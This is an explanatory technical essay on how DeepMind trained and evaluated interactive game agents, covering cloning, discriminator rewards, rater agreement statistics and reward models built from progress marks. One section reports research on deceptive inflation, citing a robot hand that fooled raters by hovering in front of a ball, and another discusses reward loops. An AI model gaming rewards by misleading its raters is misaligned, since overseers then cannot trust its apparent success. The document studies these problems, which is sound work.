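The basis of the training in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* is behavioural cloning. At each moment t of a recording, the agent's network receives everything the player had seen and read so far, written o≤t, and assigns a probability to each possible action. Training minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ ln π_θ(aₜ | o≤t),

where aₜ is the action that the player took. The loss is low if the network considered that action likely.

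A well-known weakness of cloning is that the agent trains only on situations that people got into. If it drops the duck behind the bed, it may face a scene unlike any in the recordings and will likely make another mistake. In the worst case, the performance lost to such errors grows with the square of the episode's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the loss.

Cloning was also bad at teaching words. Setters typically type one instruction in an episode of some 2,000 time steps, and the steps in which players only move or look around swamp it. The group therefore added a language-matching loss. A small classifier D, attached to the agent's network, receives an image and an instruction and estimates the probability that they belong to the same episode. It minimises

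−ln D(image, its own instruction) − ln(1 − D(image, another episode's instruction)).

To do this well, the network has to represent the objects that the words refer to. For example, if the instruction is to lift a red robot, something red will probably be in the middle of the solver's view. LOReL uses mismatched examples in much the same way, but it uses the classifier's output as the reward. In the Playroom, language matching only improves how the agent processes images and words.

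The group also trained the agent to tell whether a particular coloured object was in view, using correct answers from the simulator. When the agent played the setter, only 24% of the coloured objects it mentioned were in the room if it had been trained with cloning alone, compared with 66% if the two extra losses were added. For people, the figure was 87%.

### A reward for resembling people

Cloning uses only recordings, so the group also had the agent practise with a copy of itself. The same network had learned both roles, and it acted as the setter when given a prompt. One copy looked around a new room and typed an instruction, and the other tried to carry it out. Early in training many of these instructions were impossible, so in half of the practice episodes a program recreated a room from the recordings and replayed what the human setter had done there. The researchers call this setter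 replay.

The solver's reward during practice comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, explains that GAIL encourages an agent to behave in a way that is indistinguishable from an expert's behaviour. A separate network, called the discriminator, receives a short stretch of what the solver saw, together with the instruction. It estimates the probability D that a person was playing. Human recordings serve as its positive examples and the agent's attempts as its negative ones. At each step, the solver receives the reward

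r = −ln(1 − D).

The agent gets a reward of 2.3 when D is 0.9, but only 0.1 when D is 0.1. The discriminator keeps training as the agent improves, so the same behaviour can earn different rewards at different times. If the agent's play became identical to people's, the best possible discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere, so the agent would get a reward of about 0.7 whether it succeeded or failed.

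This reward is not a human judgement of success, because nobody watches the agent's attempts. In the discriminator's training data, all human play counts as positive, even when the person lifts the wrong toy, and all agent play counts as negative, even when the agent follows its instruction perfectly. The discriminator's input covers only about one second, which is too short to establish whether the solver opened two doors in the right order. In one episode the agent received a high reward before it had any instruction, because a waiting agent looks much like a waiting person.

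The discriminator still captures some of what success involves, since people usually do what the setter asks. Later in the same episode, the agent had to put a white robot on the bed. Its reward rose when it found the robot and again when it put the robot down. When the researchers changed the colour in the instruction to one that matched no robot in the room and ran the discriminator on the same images, most of the reward disappeared. This is only one episode, but it suggests that the discriminator had learned to connect the instruction with the images.

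The group also tried GAIL without cloning on the simple task of putting a particular object on the bed. Even with recordings of 40,498 successful human episodes, the agent never improved on its random starting behaviour. GAIL did help when the group combined it with cloning. The GAIL-only experiment is the closest the group came to testing its argument, because no Playroom experiment gave human reward to an untrained agent. The failure fits the argument, but the reward came from a discriminator, and problems in training that discriminator may have contributed.

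### What each part of the training contributed

Raters watched recordings of several versions of the agent and judged whether each had done what the setter asked. They labelled roughly 10,000 episodes per agent.

| Training | Success as solver |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning alone | 20.1% |
| With language matching and object recognition | 37.3% |
| With practice rewarded by the discriminator | 46.8% |
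| With setter replay | 57.0% |

Human solvers succeeded in more than 90% of their episodes. Agents that could not see, or could not read the instruction, succeeded in fewer than 5%. The two extra losses produced the largest improvement, 17 percentage points, and required no further work from people.

The statistical error on these percentages is about one point, but that doesn't include chance differences between training runs. The group trained each version only twice and used the scripted tests to choose which run to keep, so the order of the four versions is more certain than the sizes of the gaps between them. The order was the same when people played live with the agents, and the best agent succeeded in 59% of those episodes. When that agent played both roles, raters accepted both the instruction and the response in 40% of episodes.

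Practice with the discriminator made the agents worse at predicting what people had done in recordings kept out of training, even though raters judged these agents more successful. The cloning loss is thus a poor guide to whether an agent follows instructions. In the scripted tests, the best agent lifted the right object in 79% of attempts, compared with 93% for people. It placed one object near another in 37% of attempts, compared with 65% for people, and counted correctly in 28%, compared with 85%.

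### What more demonstrations add

To test the effect of dataset size, the group trained agents on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and a half of the Playroom recordings. Each doubling, from 34,000 episodes up to 548,000, raised the average score on the scripted tests by about the same amount. Agents that practised with the discriminator gained more from the extra data on instructions, as opposed to questions.

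Because the agents improve by the same amount each time the dataset doubles, each gain takes twice as much new data as the one before. The next gain beyond the full dataset would require another half a million episodes, or about two more years of players' time. The researchers took the trend as a sign that they could keep improving the agents simply by collecting more data. The trend supports that view, but another source of improvement would be valuable because each gain requires so much more data.

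Recordings of other games can replace many of the demonstrations for a particular skill. The researchers removed the roughly 73,000 episodes whose instructions contained "put", "position" or "place", then returned some of them. With all the other games and one eighth of these positioning episodes (some 9,000 episodes, or 140 hours of play), an agent reached 60% of the performance it had with the full data. Training on all the positioning episodes without the other games gave 7%. The agent presumably learned to walk, grasp and recognise objects from the other games.

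Agents can also combine familiar words in new ways. The researchers removed the roughly 23,000 training episodes in which an orange duck was present, but kept episodes with other ducks and other orange objects. The resulting agent could lift an orange duck on request almost as well as one trained on all the episodes.

### Imitation alone in the Playhouse

The Playhouse agent, described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, was trained with a simpler method. The group kept cloning and language matching but dropped the discriminator, the learned setter and all information from inside the simulator. It also changed the network so that the agent plans eight small movements at a time.

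According to the paper's results section, the agent succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the rate that human solvers achieved. The abstract is less precise and gives the agent's success rate with cooperative people as 75%. The person playing the setter judged each attempt. Setters behaved as they would with a human partner and did not look for weaknesses, so the agent would probably do worse with someone who tried to confuse it.

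The new design accounts for part of the improvement over the Playroom agent. Trained on the old Playroom recordings, it beat the earlier agent, which used cloning and extra losses, by 20% on average in the scripted tests. That earlier agent averaged 45%, and the best agent with a discriminator averaged 57%. If the 20% means percentage points, cloning with the new network averaged about 65%, more than the best discriminator agent, but if it is a relative gain, the average was about 54%, slightly less.

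In the Playhouse, the benefit of more data was harder to measure. Larger models had little effect on the total loss on held-out recordings, and the language loss soon began to rise, a sign that the agent was memorising its training examples. Even so, people judged agents with larger networks and more training data to be more successful. They also preferred agents trained well past the point where the language loss was lowest.

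Once the agent had learned from the main dataset, it needed few demonstrations to learn a new word. With less than 12 hours of human play involving a drum, an object new to the agent, it reached its best performance at lifting the drum and naming its colour. About one hour was enough for it to learn the verb "to clear", which meant removing everything from a table or shelf, something it had been unable to do before.

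Cloning copies people's mistakes along with their skills. The Playroom recordings contain spelling errors, clumsy movements and lapses of attention, and the cloning loss does not mark them as undesirable. The DeepMind group therefore regarded human feedback as the next step, and by then its agents were good enough to benefit. A success-or-failure verdict carries an average of 0.99 bits of information at the best Playroom agent's success rate of 57%, and still 0.88 bits at 70%.

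## Judging whole episodes: how verdicts are collected and how often raters agree

A verdict on an agent that succeeds 57% of the time carries 0.99 bits of information only if the rater never makes a mistake. If raters mislabel 12% of successes and 12% of failures, which is close to what DeepMind measured, it carries about 0.46 bits. The amount of information therefore depends heavily on how raters give verdicts and how often they are wrong.

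### Watching recordings and playing live

For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, raters watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint, saw the typed messages, and could skip back and forth with the mouse. They marked the first moment of success with a small spike on a timeline. A recording without a spike counted as a failure. The tool also let raters draw a continuous curve of how well the solver was doing, but the group stopped using this because it took too long and the curves were inconsistent across raters and task types.

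The group shortened the recordings to make the work easier. Each clip began with the instruction, ended five seconds after the solver's first typed message, and lasted at most a minute. Over 95% of human episodes ended within that minute, but the cuts affect what counts as success. Only the solver's first answer counted, so a solver that corrected a wrong answer still failed. A solver that needed 70 seconds to find the duck also failed. Raters judged setters by what the setters had seen before typing. A setter that asked for a blue teddy bear without looking around the room failed, even if the room contained one.

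The simulator can produce recordings much faster than real time, and a rater can usually judge one faster than a person could play the episode. This speed let the group collect about 10,000 labelled episodes per agent. The weakness is that the agent has no real partner, because the setter was a replay from an old human episode. It could not react and sometimes disturbed objects that the agent needed. The group also had to leave out requests to hand something over, which need cooperation.

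Live play does not have this problem. People played the setter with four of the agents in 27,895 episodes, and raters later judged the recordings with the same tool. The success rates were close to those from the replayed episodes and ranked the agents in the same order, so the cheaper replay method seems to lose little for short tasks. The best agent did two percentage points better live. The group suggests this is perhaps because a live setter can keep out of the agent's way.

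*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes drawbacks of live play in the Playhouse, where the setters gave the verdicts themselves. Evaluating each agent took about 2,200 episodes, or some 180 hours of play. Scores varied between setters and between sessions with the same setter. Setters also tended to give weaker agents somewhat easier instructions.

That last habit can hide real differences between agents. Suppose a weak agent succeeds at 60% of easy instructions and 20% of hard ones, and a strong agent at 80% and 40%. With equal numbers of easy and hard instructions, they score 40% and 60%. If setters make three quarters of the weak agent's instructions easy, its score rises to 50% and the gap between the agents halves, although neither agent has changed.

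### The Standardised Test Suite

DeepMind built the Standardised Test Suite (STS) to give every agent the same instructions. The researchers searched a month of recorded games between people, none of which they had used for training. They picked ten scenarios, some easy and some hard, in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes-or-no questions.

At the start of a test, a program replays the recorded game and forces the agent to repeat the human solver's actions. At a set moment, such as just after the instruction, the agent takes over for a fixed time. In one scenario, the instruction is "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". One agent instead picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. Raters watch each continuation and place one marker, at the first success or failure, so an agent that fails and then corrects itself counts as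 having failed.

Each agent continues each of the 160 scenarios ten times, for a total of 1,600 continuations. The repetitions average out the agent's random choices, so the statistical error on its score for these scenarios is only about one percentage point. The score is a less precise estimate of how the agent would do on other instructions. In the extreme case, where an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given scenario, ten repetitions give no more information than one, and the error in that estimate is closer to four points.

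The researchers ranked the same agents with the STS and with live play. The rank correlation between the two was 0.81, where 1 means the same order. The correlation with live play was 0.64 for the scripted tests and 0.46 for log probability, which measures how well an agent predicts what people did in recordings. Log probability weights every action equally, so a single grasp on which the whole task depends counts no more than any of the many moments when the player did nothing.

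Judging from the reported p-values, the comparison covered only about 19 agents. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.55 to 0.92, and a measured 0.64 with a true correlation of about 0.25 to 0.85. The STS is probably the best substitute for live play, but its lead over the scripted tests is uncertain. Live play is also a noisy standard. The STS scores agreed better with the scripted tests and with log probability than the live scores did, as expected if variation among setters had added noise to the live scores.

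The STS took less than a sixth of the human hours that live play did. With 25% fewer raters, the group could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month, and it eventually tested more than 500. The STS also works for agents that are too slow to play in real time, including the group's best one.

However, the STS can't test conversation or any task in which the two players have to work together, because the setter stands still after the agent takes over. The simulator must also restore a recorded situation exactly, which is probably impossible with a physical robot. Finally, scores can overstate the ability of an agent that guesses. The version that could not see did reasonably well on questions, since many have only a few plausible answers, but failed nearly all the instructions to do something.

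### How often raters agree

To measure agreement, the Playroom group had several raters label some of the episodes. It treated the majority label as correct, counted ties as failures, and calculated the percentage of individual labels that matched. The text of the paper gives 87.56% for human solvers and 91.88% for human setters, but a table in its appendix swaps these figures. The table is probably right, since its columns at least make sense for the agents. For instance, it shows 98% agreement on the blind agent as a solver, a role in which it nearly always failed, and 88% on the same agent as a setter.

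Either figure looks better than it is. Raters marked 93% of human episodes as successful. Two raters who each said "success" 93% of the time without watching anything would agree in

0.93² + 0.07² = 87%

of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

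If two such raters agreed on 92% of episodes, κ would be only about 0.39. This value doesn't apply directly to DeepMind's figures, which compare each label with a majority instead of another rater's label. Each rater's own vote counts towards that majority, which inflates agreement, so even three raters who tossed coins would match their majority 75% of the time.

*RealityBench* (2026), in which people judged whether images documented physical work acceptably, shows that raw agreement can be misleading. Pairs of raters agreed 90% of the time on one set of about 30 images and only 78% on another. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was almost the same for both sets, at 0.58 and 0.56.

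Balanced accuracy deals with the problem by scoring successes and failures separately and averaging the two. A rater who says "success" every time gets 93% of human episodes right but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The raters' balanced accuracy was 88.2% on human episodes and 90.2% in a separate comparison that mixed human and agent episodes.

Raw agreement and balanced accuracy together also give an estimate of how well raters recognise each outcome. Let p be the success rate, and let a and b be the shares of successes and failures that a rater labels correctly. Then raw agreement is pa + (1 − p)b and balanced accuracy is (a + b)/2. The last two columns of the table give the solutions for a and b, assuming that the episodes with several labels had the same success rate as the rest.

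| Solver | Success rate | Raw agreement | Balanced accuracy | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 92% | 84% |
| Agent trained by cloning alone | 20% | 94.1% | 89.9% | 83% | 97% |
| Agent that could not see | 2% | 98.2% | 84.3% | 70% | 99% |

Raters do worse on whichever outcome is rare, perhaps partly because the majority verdict is sometimes wrong. When an agent almost never succeeds, a larger share of the episodes the majority judges successful are borderline or misjudged, and a careful rater will disagree with some of those verdicts.

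The STS has a cleaner check, because raters' own votes cannot influence the correct answer. The researchers randomly mix reference episodes, whose correct labels they know, into the raters' work. Raters reach nearly 90% balanced accuracy on these episodes, but they would do worse on ordinary ones if the researchers mostly chose clear cases as references.

### Mistakes and differences over meaning

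The appendix to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* partly separates raters' mistakes from disagreements about what words like "near" mean, which the Playroom study did not try to do.

Human players averaged only about 73% on the STS scenarios, although experts came close to 100%. To find out why, the researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. The player was at fault in 59 of them: 25 had not attempted the task, 19 had been clumsy or inattentive, 13 had run out of time, and two had trouble with the controls.

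The other 41 came from the rating. Only 11 were plain mistakes, in which the rater had marked a success as a failure. In 15 cases the rater had been too strict, for example by failing a solver who typed an unnecessary message, or by rejecting a row of potted plants because some lay on their sides. The remaining 15 were ambiguous, mostly over colours, such as shades of pink and off-white, or over the number of objects in a room where some were hard to see.

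About three quarters of the problems with the ratings involved a judgement about what the instruction required. The researchers' own classification involves the same sort of judgement. For example, someone who asks for a row of potted plants might well be annoyed to find them lying on their sides, and would agree with the "strict" rater.

The audit also gives a rough estimate of how much rating errors lowered the human score. Of every 100 attempts, raters marked 27 as failures. If 41% of those verdicts were wrong, 11 more attempts succeeded and the true score is about 84%. If only the plain mistakes were wrong, it is about 76%. In the first case, raters rejected 11 of 84 successful attempts, or 13%, which fits the balanced accuracy of nearly 90%. The researchers did not review any attempts marked as successes, so we cannot tell from the audit how many failures raters wrongly marked as successes.

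Mistakes and differences over meaning need different remedies. More raters or a better tool will reduce mistakes. But if six out of ten raters accept a cup's position as "near", the other four have not necessarily made a mistake, and another vote in favour would not resolve the disagreement. The split estimates how likely the next person is to be satisfied, so a reward model could learn to output 0.6 for that position. Taking the majority label replaces the 0.6 with a 1 and hides the disagreement.

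Written guidelines can make raters more consistent, for instance by stating whether plants have to stand upright. But every such rule replaces the raters' understanding of an instruction with the researchers' definition, which is what asking people was meant to avoid. Raters can also disagree about the rule itself, as they did for one set of images in *RealityBench*, and the developers then stopped scoring whether those images were acceptable.

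### What wrong verdicts do to the data

Errors matter most when one outcome is rare. Take 1,000 episodes by an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, and raters who label 88% of successes and 88% of failures correctly. They mark 88 of the 100 successes as successes, but also 108 of the 900 failures. Of the 196 episodes labelled "success", only 45% really are successes. In general, the share of correct "success" labels is

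pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

With the same raters and a success rate of 50%, 88% of the "success" labels are correct. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, nearly all the "success" labels are correct, but only 45% of the "failure" labels are.

The assumption that raters accept 12% of all failures is probably too pessimistic for a weak agent, because raters are unlikely to mistake aimless wandering for putting a duck on a shelf. With the estimates in the table above, about 87% of the "success" labels for the cloned agent match the majority, and even for the blind agent 59% do. Near misses are more likely to fool raters, and they become a larger share of the failures as an agent improves. The rate at which raters wrongly accept failures may therefore rise during training, so a rate measured on an early agent may not hold for a later one.

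For comparing agents, the errors do less damage. If a and b are both 88%, an agent with true success rate p gets a measured rate of

0.12 + 0.76p.

True rates of 10% and 90% appear as 20% and 80%. Differences between agents shrink by about a quarter, but their order stays the same as long as raters make errors at the same rate for all of them. Researchers who know a and b can also recover p by inverting the formula, but this does not correct the individual labels used to train a reward model.

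The usual remedy is to ask several people. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, for example, settled disagreements between raters by majority vote and took the median of the moments at which raters saw the first success. If three raters are each right 88% of the time and err independently, their majority is right with probability

0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 = 96%.

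For the agent that succeeds 10% of the time, this raises the share of "success" labels that are correct from 45% to 73%, but triples the cost.

However, raters don't err independently when an instruction is ambiguous or when they all overlook the same thing. Suppose that half of the 12% error comes from episodes that every rater gets wrong, and the other half from random slips. A majority of three is then right only 93% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 94%. Once majority voting has removed most of the random slips, the money is better spent on labelling new episodes.

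### Agreement in newer robot evaluations

In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 6,500 attempts by simulated robots at 65 basic kitchen actions, such as closing a door or turning a knob, and compared them with automatic judgements. The simulator's scripted checks agreed with the human verdicts on only 69% of attempts, even though they had access to the exact position of every object. One check accepted a mug lying on its side under a coffee dispenser, and another accepted a blender lid that touched the blender but did not cover the opening. The team's own automatic judge, also called PROVE, agreed with the human labels on 96.8% of attempts. When it disagreed with the scripted checks about attempts by four publicly available robot-control programs, human reviewers working blind agreed with PROVE in 95.4% of cases. No judge can predict a rater's random mistakes,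 so the 96.8% agreement also suggests that such mistakes affected no more than about 3% of the human labels.

Raters agree less on longer recordings. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two people annotated each of 914 clips for testing world models, which are networks that predict how a robot's surroundings will change. Their agreement on whether a clip contained a failure fell steadily from κ = 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to κ = 0.63 for clips of more than 80 seconds. That supports DeepMind's decision to show raters a minute at most, though longer clips may also contain harder tasks and offer more chances for something to go wrong.

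In several other projects, raters judged how well a robot performed instead of whether it succeeded. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted 908 successful attempts into high, medium and low quality, and their agreement was κ = 0.85. They used written criteria for each type of task, such as how often the robot could drop the object. For *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored each robot episode from 1 to 10. The reliability was 0.88 for a single expert's score and 0.99 for the average of all ten, where 1 would mean that the experts' scores did not differ at all.

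The experts in *Eval-Actions* knew whether the robot had completed the task. If they gave failed attempts low scores for that reason, they agreed partly because they already knew the outcome, which a rater giving a verdict has to work out from the video. *BOT-Scale* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.951 for the average of eight people who rated 800 videos of simulated robots from 1 to 5. By the standard formula, that is about 0.71 for one person. Averaging makes the scores more stable, but high reliability does not rule out an error that all eight people share.

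Large evaluations of physical robots do not always include figures on rater agreement. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested seven robot-control programs at seven universities. In each session, an evaluator arranged a scene, made up an instruction, and ran two randomly chosen programs one after the other without knowing which they were. The evaluator gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one, and explained the choice, then scored the other five programs on the same task. The sessions produced 612 comparisons and 4,284 attempts in total.

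This procedure prevents the bias that DeepMind found in live play. The evaluator chooses the instruction before seeing either program act, and both programs get the same one, so a weaker program cannot receive easier tasks. The researchers computed a reference ranking from the scores for all seven programs and found that about 100 of the paired comparisons were enough to reproduce it well. But the same evaluators supplied both the scores and the comparisons, so any preference they share would affect both.

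Atreya and colleagues do not report how often two evaluators would have given the same attempt the same score, but in 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match their own progress scores. Most of these mismatches need not be mistakes. In one session, both programs took an object out of a bowl and got full marks, but the evaluator preferred the one that put it down on the table beside the bowl, as a person would. In another, both programs finished the task, but one dropped the computer mouse too early and had to pick it up again. A verdict of success or failure would have been the same for both attempts in each session.

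### What raters cannot see

Raters also make mistakes when the recording does not show what they need to see. In a 2017 experiment, raters judged a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be grasping it. More raters would not have helped, since they would all have watched the same misleading video.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mention this case and analyse the general problem mathematically. Let s be everything that happens in an episode and G(s) its true value. The human sees only an observation o, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which episodes s′ could have produced it. If o follows directly from s, the episode's apparent value is the average over that belief:

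G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), summed over all possible episodes s′.

The overestimation error is G_obs(s) − G(s) when that difference is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is the same with the two terms swapped. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary training on human comparisons favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, even with unlimited data. The same reasoning applies to verdicts if G is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

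Suppose raters accept 80% of episodes in which the hand covers the ball, because they believe this usually means a grasp. A policy that tries to grasp the ball succeeds 60% of the time and visibly drops it otherwise. Raters accept 80% of its successes and none of its failures, so its average reward is 0.48. A policy that always covers the ball without grasping it earns 0.8, so training on these verdicts would favour the second policy. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy gains by making people overestimate it. The reward alone is enough to produce this behaviour, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

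The opposite problem is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real performance to make its success easier to see. A third policy might lift the ball towards the camera after grasping it. Raters would then accept every success, but the extra movement would make the hand drop the ball more often, so the policy would succeed only 55% of the time. Its average reward would still be higher than that of the policy that succeeds 60% of the time, 0.55 against 0.48. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the highest apparent value is not actually the best, it must show at least one of these two problems, provided that the same events always look the same to the human.

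A training method that accounts for what people can and cannot see can sometimes recover the true values. In other cases, the feedback fits several different sets of values, and no amount of data is enough to tell which is correct. The method also requires information about what people believe about the parts they cannot see, which is difficult to find out in practice.

DeepMind's games have a milder version of this problem. The Playroom raters saw only what the solver saw after the instruction was given. If the setter asks how many balls are in the room, a solver that noticed one behind the bed earlier may answer correctly, while the rater counts one fewer and marks the answer wrong. This may explain some of the ambiguous cases in the STS audit, where raters disagreed about the number of objects because some were out of sight.

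Extra cameras are a simple improvement. PROVE checks the end of an attempt from three viewpoints, with six images from each. Lyu and colleagues explain that in a single view, a gripper close to the camera can hide an object the robot has already put down, so a judge wrongly concludes that the robot has not released it. An evaluator in the same room as the robot can walk round the table to check from other angles.

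More viewpoints do not help if the evidence appears earlier in the episode. In one of the kitchen tasks, the robot had to lower the heat under a kettle. It turned the knob up instead, but the new setting was still within the low range, so the episode passed the simulator's check. The final images look like a success from every angle, so a rater can spot the error only by comparing them with the start.

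## Marking progress and mistakes within an episode

In the kettle task, a rater who labels moments instead of outcomes can place a negative mark when the robot turns the knob the wrong way, so nobody has to work out the mistake from the final images. DeepMind trained a reward model on more than five million such progress marks, which its raters placed on recordings from the Playhouse. An agent that had already learned to imitate people was then trained with this reward model and succeeded in 89% of live interactions.

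### Why whole episodes are hard to compare

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that raters mark progress and mistakes within an episode because comparing different episodes can be like comparing apples and oranges. Suppose the solver counts the candles correctly in one episode and stacks two of the three books the setter requested in another. A rater who prefers the first episode may just be reacting to the easier task. A reward model trained on many such choices would partly learn which instructions tend to go well, and the agent does not control its instructions.

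Starting two episodes from the same situation would make them more alike, but long interactions still diverge, because a different first answer from the agent leads the setter to say something else. People can instead judge different moments of one episode against each other, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls "inter-temporal feedback".

Comparisons have another weakness, even when the task is the same. A failed episode can contain a good grasp and a successful one can contain a drop, so a preference for one whole episode doesn't identify which actions deserve a reward. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Event2Reward*. They started with a model that estimates progress, trained on successful episodes with the share of time elapsed as the label. They then trained it further on flawed episodes, using either preferences between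 whole episodes or relations within one, such as that a robot has made less progress after dropping a cup than before. Simulated robots practised four tasks with the resulting rewards. Averaged over the practice period, they succeeded in 36.7% of test episodes with the relations, 19.4% with the preferences and 19.6% with neither, so the preferences didn't help in this experiment.

### Drawing a curve or clicking a mark

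*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), an earlier DeepMind paper, describes reward sketching, in which people draw a curve of the robot's progress. The curve gives much more detail than a mark. As the rater moves the cursor along the timeline, the screen shows the matching video frame, and the cursor's height sets a value between 0 and 1. A green band at the top of the scale is for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

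Raters largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but not on the scale. One might draw a firm grasp at 0.3 and another at 0.6. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model r mainly on the order of the frames. If a sketch puts frame q more than 0.2 above frame t from the same episode, the loss is

max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1),

which falls to zero once the model scores q at least 0.1 above t. A second loss pushes the score above 0.9 for frames that the rater drew as successful and below 0.7 for the others.

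The researchers collected 894 sketched episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. The trained robot succeeded in eight of ten lifts and six of ten stacks under normal conditions, and in 74% of 50 attempts with the cloth. Each task had its own reward model, which did not read any instruction. Separate models would be unworkable in the Playhouse, where the instructions vary so much. Sketching also suits only tasks in which people can rank the moments of an episode. Cabi and colleagues say it suits walking poorly, because the same positions recur.

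In the Playhouse study, raters clicked on moments instead of drawing. They saw the recordings much as the Playroom raters had. Under the guidance, a moment earned a positive mark if the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark if the solver made a clear mistake or took an irrelevant action. In the orange duck example, the negative events include knocking over other objects and wandering into the wrong room. Raters also marked everything the solver typed. If the setter says "Put the ball in the box" and the solver asks whether to use the white or the red one, the question earns a positive mark because it is relevant.

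Some recordings showed two people, and others showed a person with the cloned agent. In a third kind, a second person watched the agent and took control of its body when it failed, so these recordings contain a mistake followed by its correction. Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, which is about 14 per five-minute episode, or one every 21 seconds.

On average 1.2 people rated each episode, so at most a fifth of the episodes had a second rater. Abramson and colleagues show one episode with marks from six people but do not report how often raters agreed. The closest figure comes from Nie and colleagues, who had people and a vision-language model independently label 8,146 robot episodes. The people and the model agreed on the main type of event, such as a stall or a loss of progress, in 87.6% of episodes. The figure does not measure agreement on when the event happened.

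### From marks to a utility

A mark labels one moment, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, so Abramson and colleagues trained a network to compute a utility U for any point in an episode. The network takes in everything the solver has seen and read up to that point, including the instruction. It has the same design as the cloned agent and starts from that agent's weights.

The method adapts the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns a difference in utility into the probability that a person prefers one option to another. Here the two options are an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂ of the same episode, with utilities U₁ and U₂:

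P(later moment preferred) = σ(U₂ − U₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal utilities give a probability of 50%. If the later moment's utility is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. The researchers call their version the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. During training, the marks between each pair of moments determine which loss is used.

| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss | Effect of training |
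|---|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln σ(U₂ − U₁) | Raises the later utility above the earlier one |
| Only negative | −ln σ(U₁ − U₂) | Lowers the later utility below the earlier one |
| None | C(U₂ − U₁)² | Pulls the two utilities together |
| Both kinds | None | The program skips the pair |

The constant C determines how strongly unmarked stretches hold the utility level. If the utility rises by 2 across a positive mark, the loss is 0.13, but if it falls by 2, the loss is 2.13. (These losses come from the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The formula in its main text lacks the minus sign, so as a loss it could fall without limit.)

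In one attempt, the agent picks up the duck, enters the bedroom and puts the duck on the bed. All the marks between the start and the moment it enters the bedroom are positive, so training raises the utility over that stretch. The negative mark when the duck lands on the bed then lowers it. The marks between the start and the end are mixed, so the program skips that pair. The marks therefore don't determine whether leaving the duck on the bed is better or worse than never having touched it. A sketch would settle the question, because the rater has to draw the end of the curve either above or below the beginning.

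The marks don't directly measure how much a step contributes to the task either. If 90% of the marks on an action are positive and 10% are negative, the loss on those marks is lowest when the utility rises by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 99% are positive, the loss is lowest at a rise of about 4.6. The utility can therefore rise more for an easily recognised step than for one that contributes more but divides the raters.

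The researchers also created artificial failures. With a probability of 0.33 per episode, they replaced either the setter's instruction or the solver's words with those from another episode. A recording of someone carrying the duck to the shelf might come with an instruction to count the chairs. Without such examples, the network could learn that picking things up is good regardless of what the setter asked for. As with LOReL's mismatched sentences, a few of these labels will be wrong.

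In one recording kept out of training, the setter asked for a row of yellow fruit. The reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it took a red one. In another, the researchers replaced the agent's correct answers with wrong ones, and the reward turned negative, though less so for plausible wrong answers than for nonsense.

### Rewarding changes in utility

At each step the agent receives the change in utility as its reward:

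r = U(next) − U(now).

Suppose the utility is 0 while the agent's hands are empty and 1 while it holds the duck. If the agent picks the duck up, drops it and picks it up again, its rewards are +1, −1 and +1. They add up to 1, the same as for picking it up once. Without discounting, the sum over any episode telescopes, which means that all the intermediate utilities cancel:

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (U_T − U_T₋₁) = U_T − U₀.

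Extra rewards for progress can encourage an agent to move in loops. One early agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such faults to extra rewards that are not differences in a potential, a number that depends only on the current state.

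In the Playhouse, protection against loops also depends on the raters. The utility takes the whole history as input, so it can differ between the first and second time the agent holds the duck. If a rater marks both pick-ups but overlooks the drop, the only mark between the first grip and the second is positive. Training then pushes the utility of the second grip above that of the first, and an agent could gain by putting the duck down and picking it up again. Abramson and colleagues do not report any agent doing this, but their method has no separate safeguard against it.

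Their agent also discounts later rewards, with γ = 0.96 per step, so a reward 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. If the agent drops the duck 10 steps after picking it up and recovers it 10 steps later, the discounted total is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ + 0.96²⁰ = 1 − 0.66 + 0.44 = 0.78.

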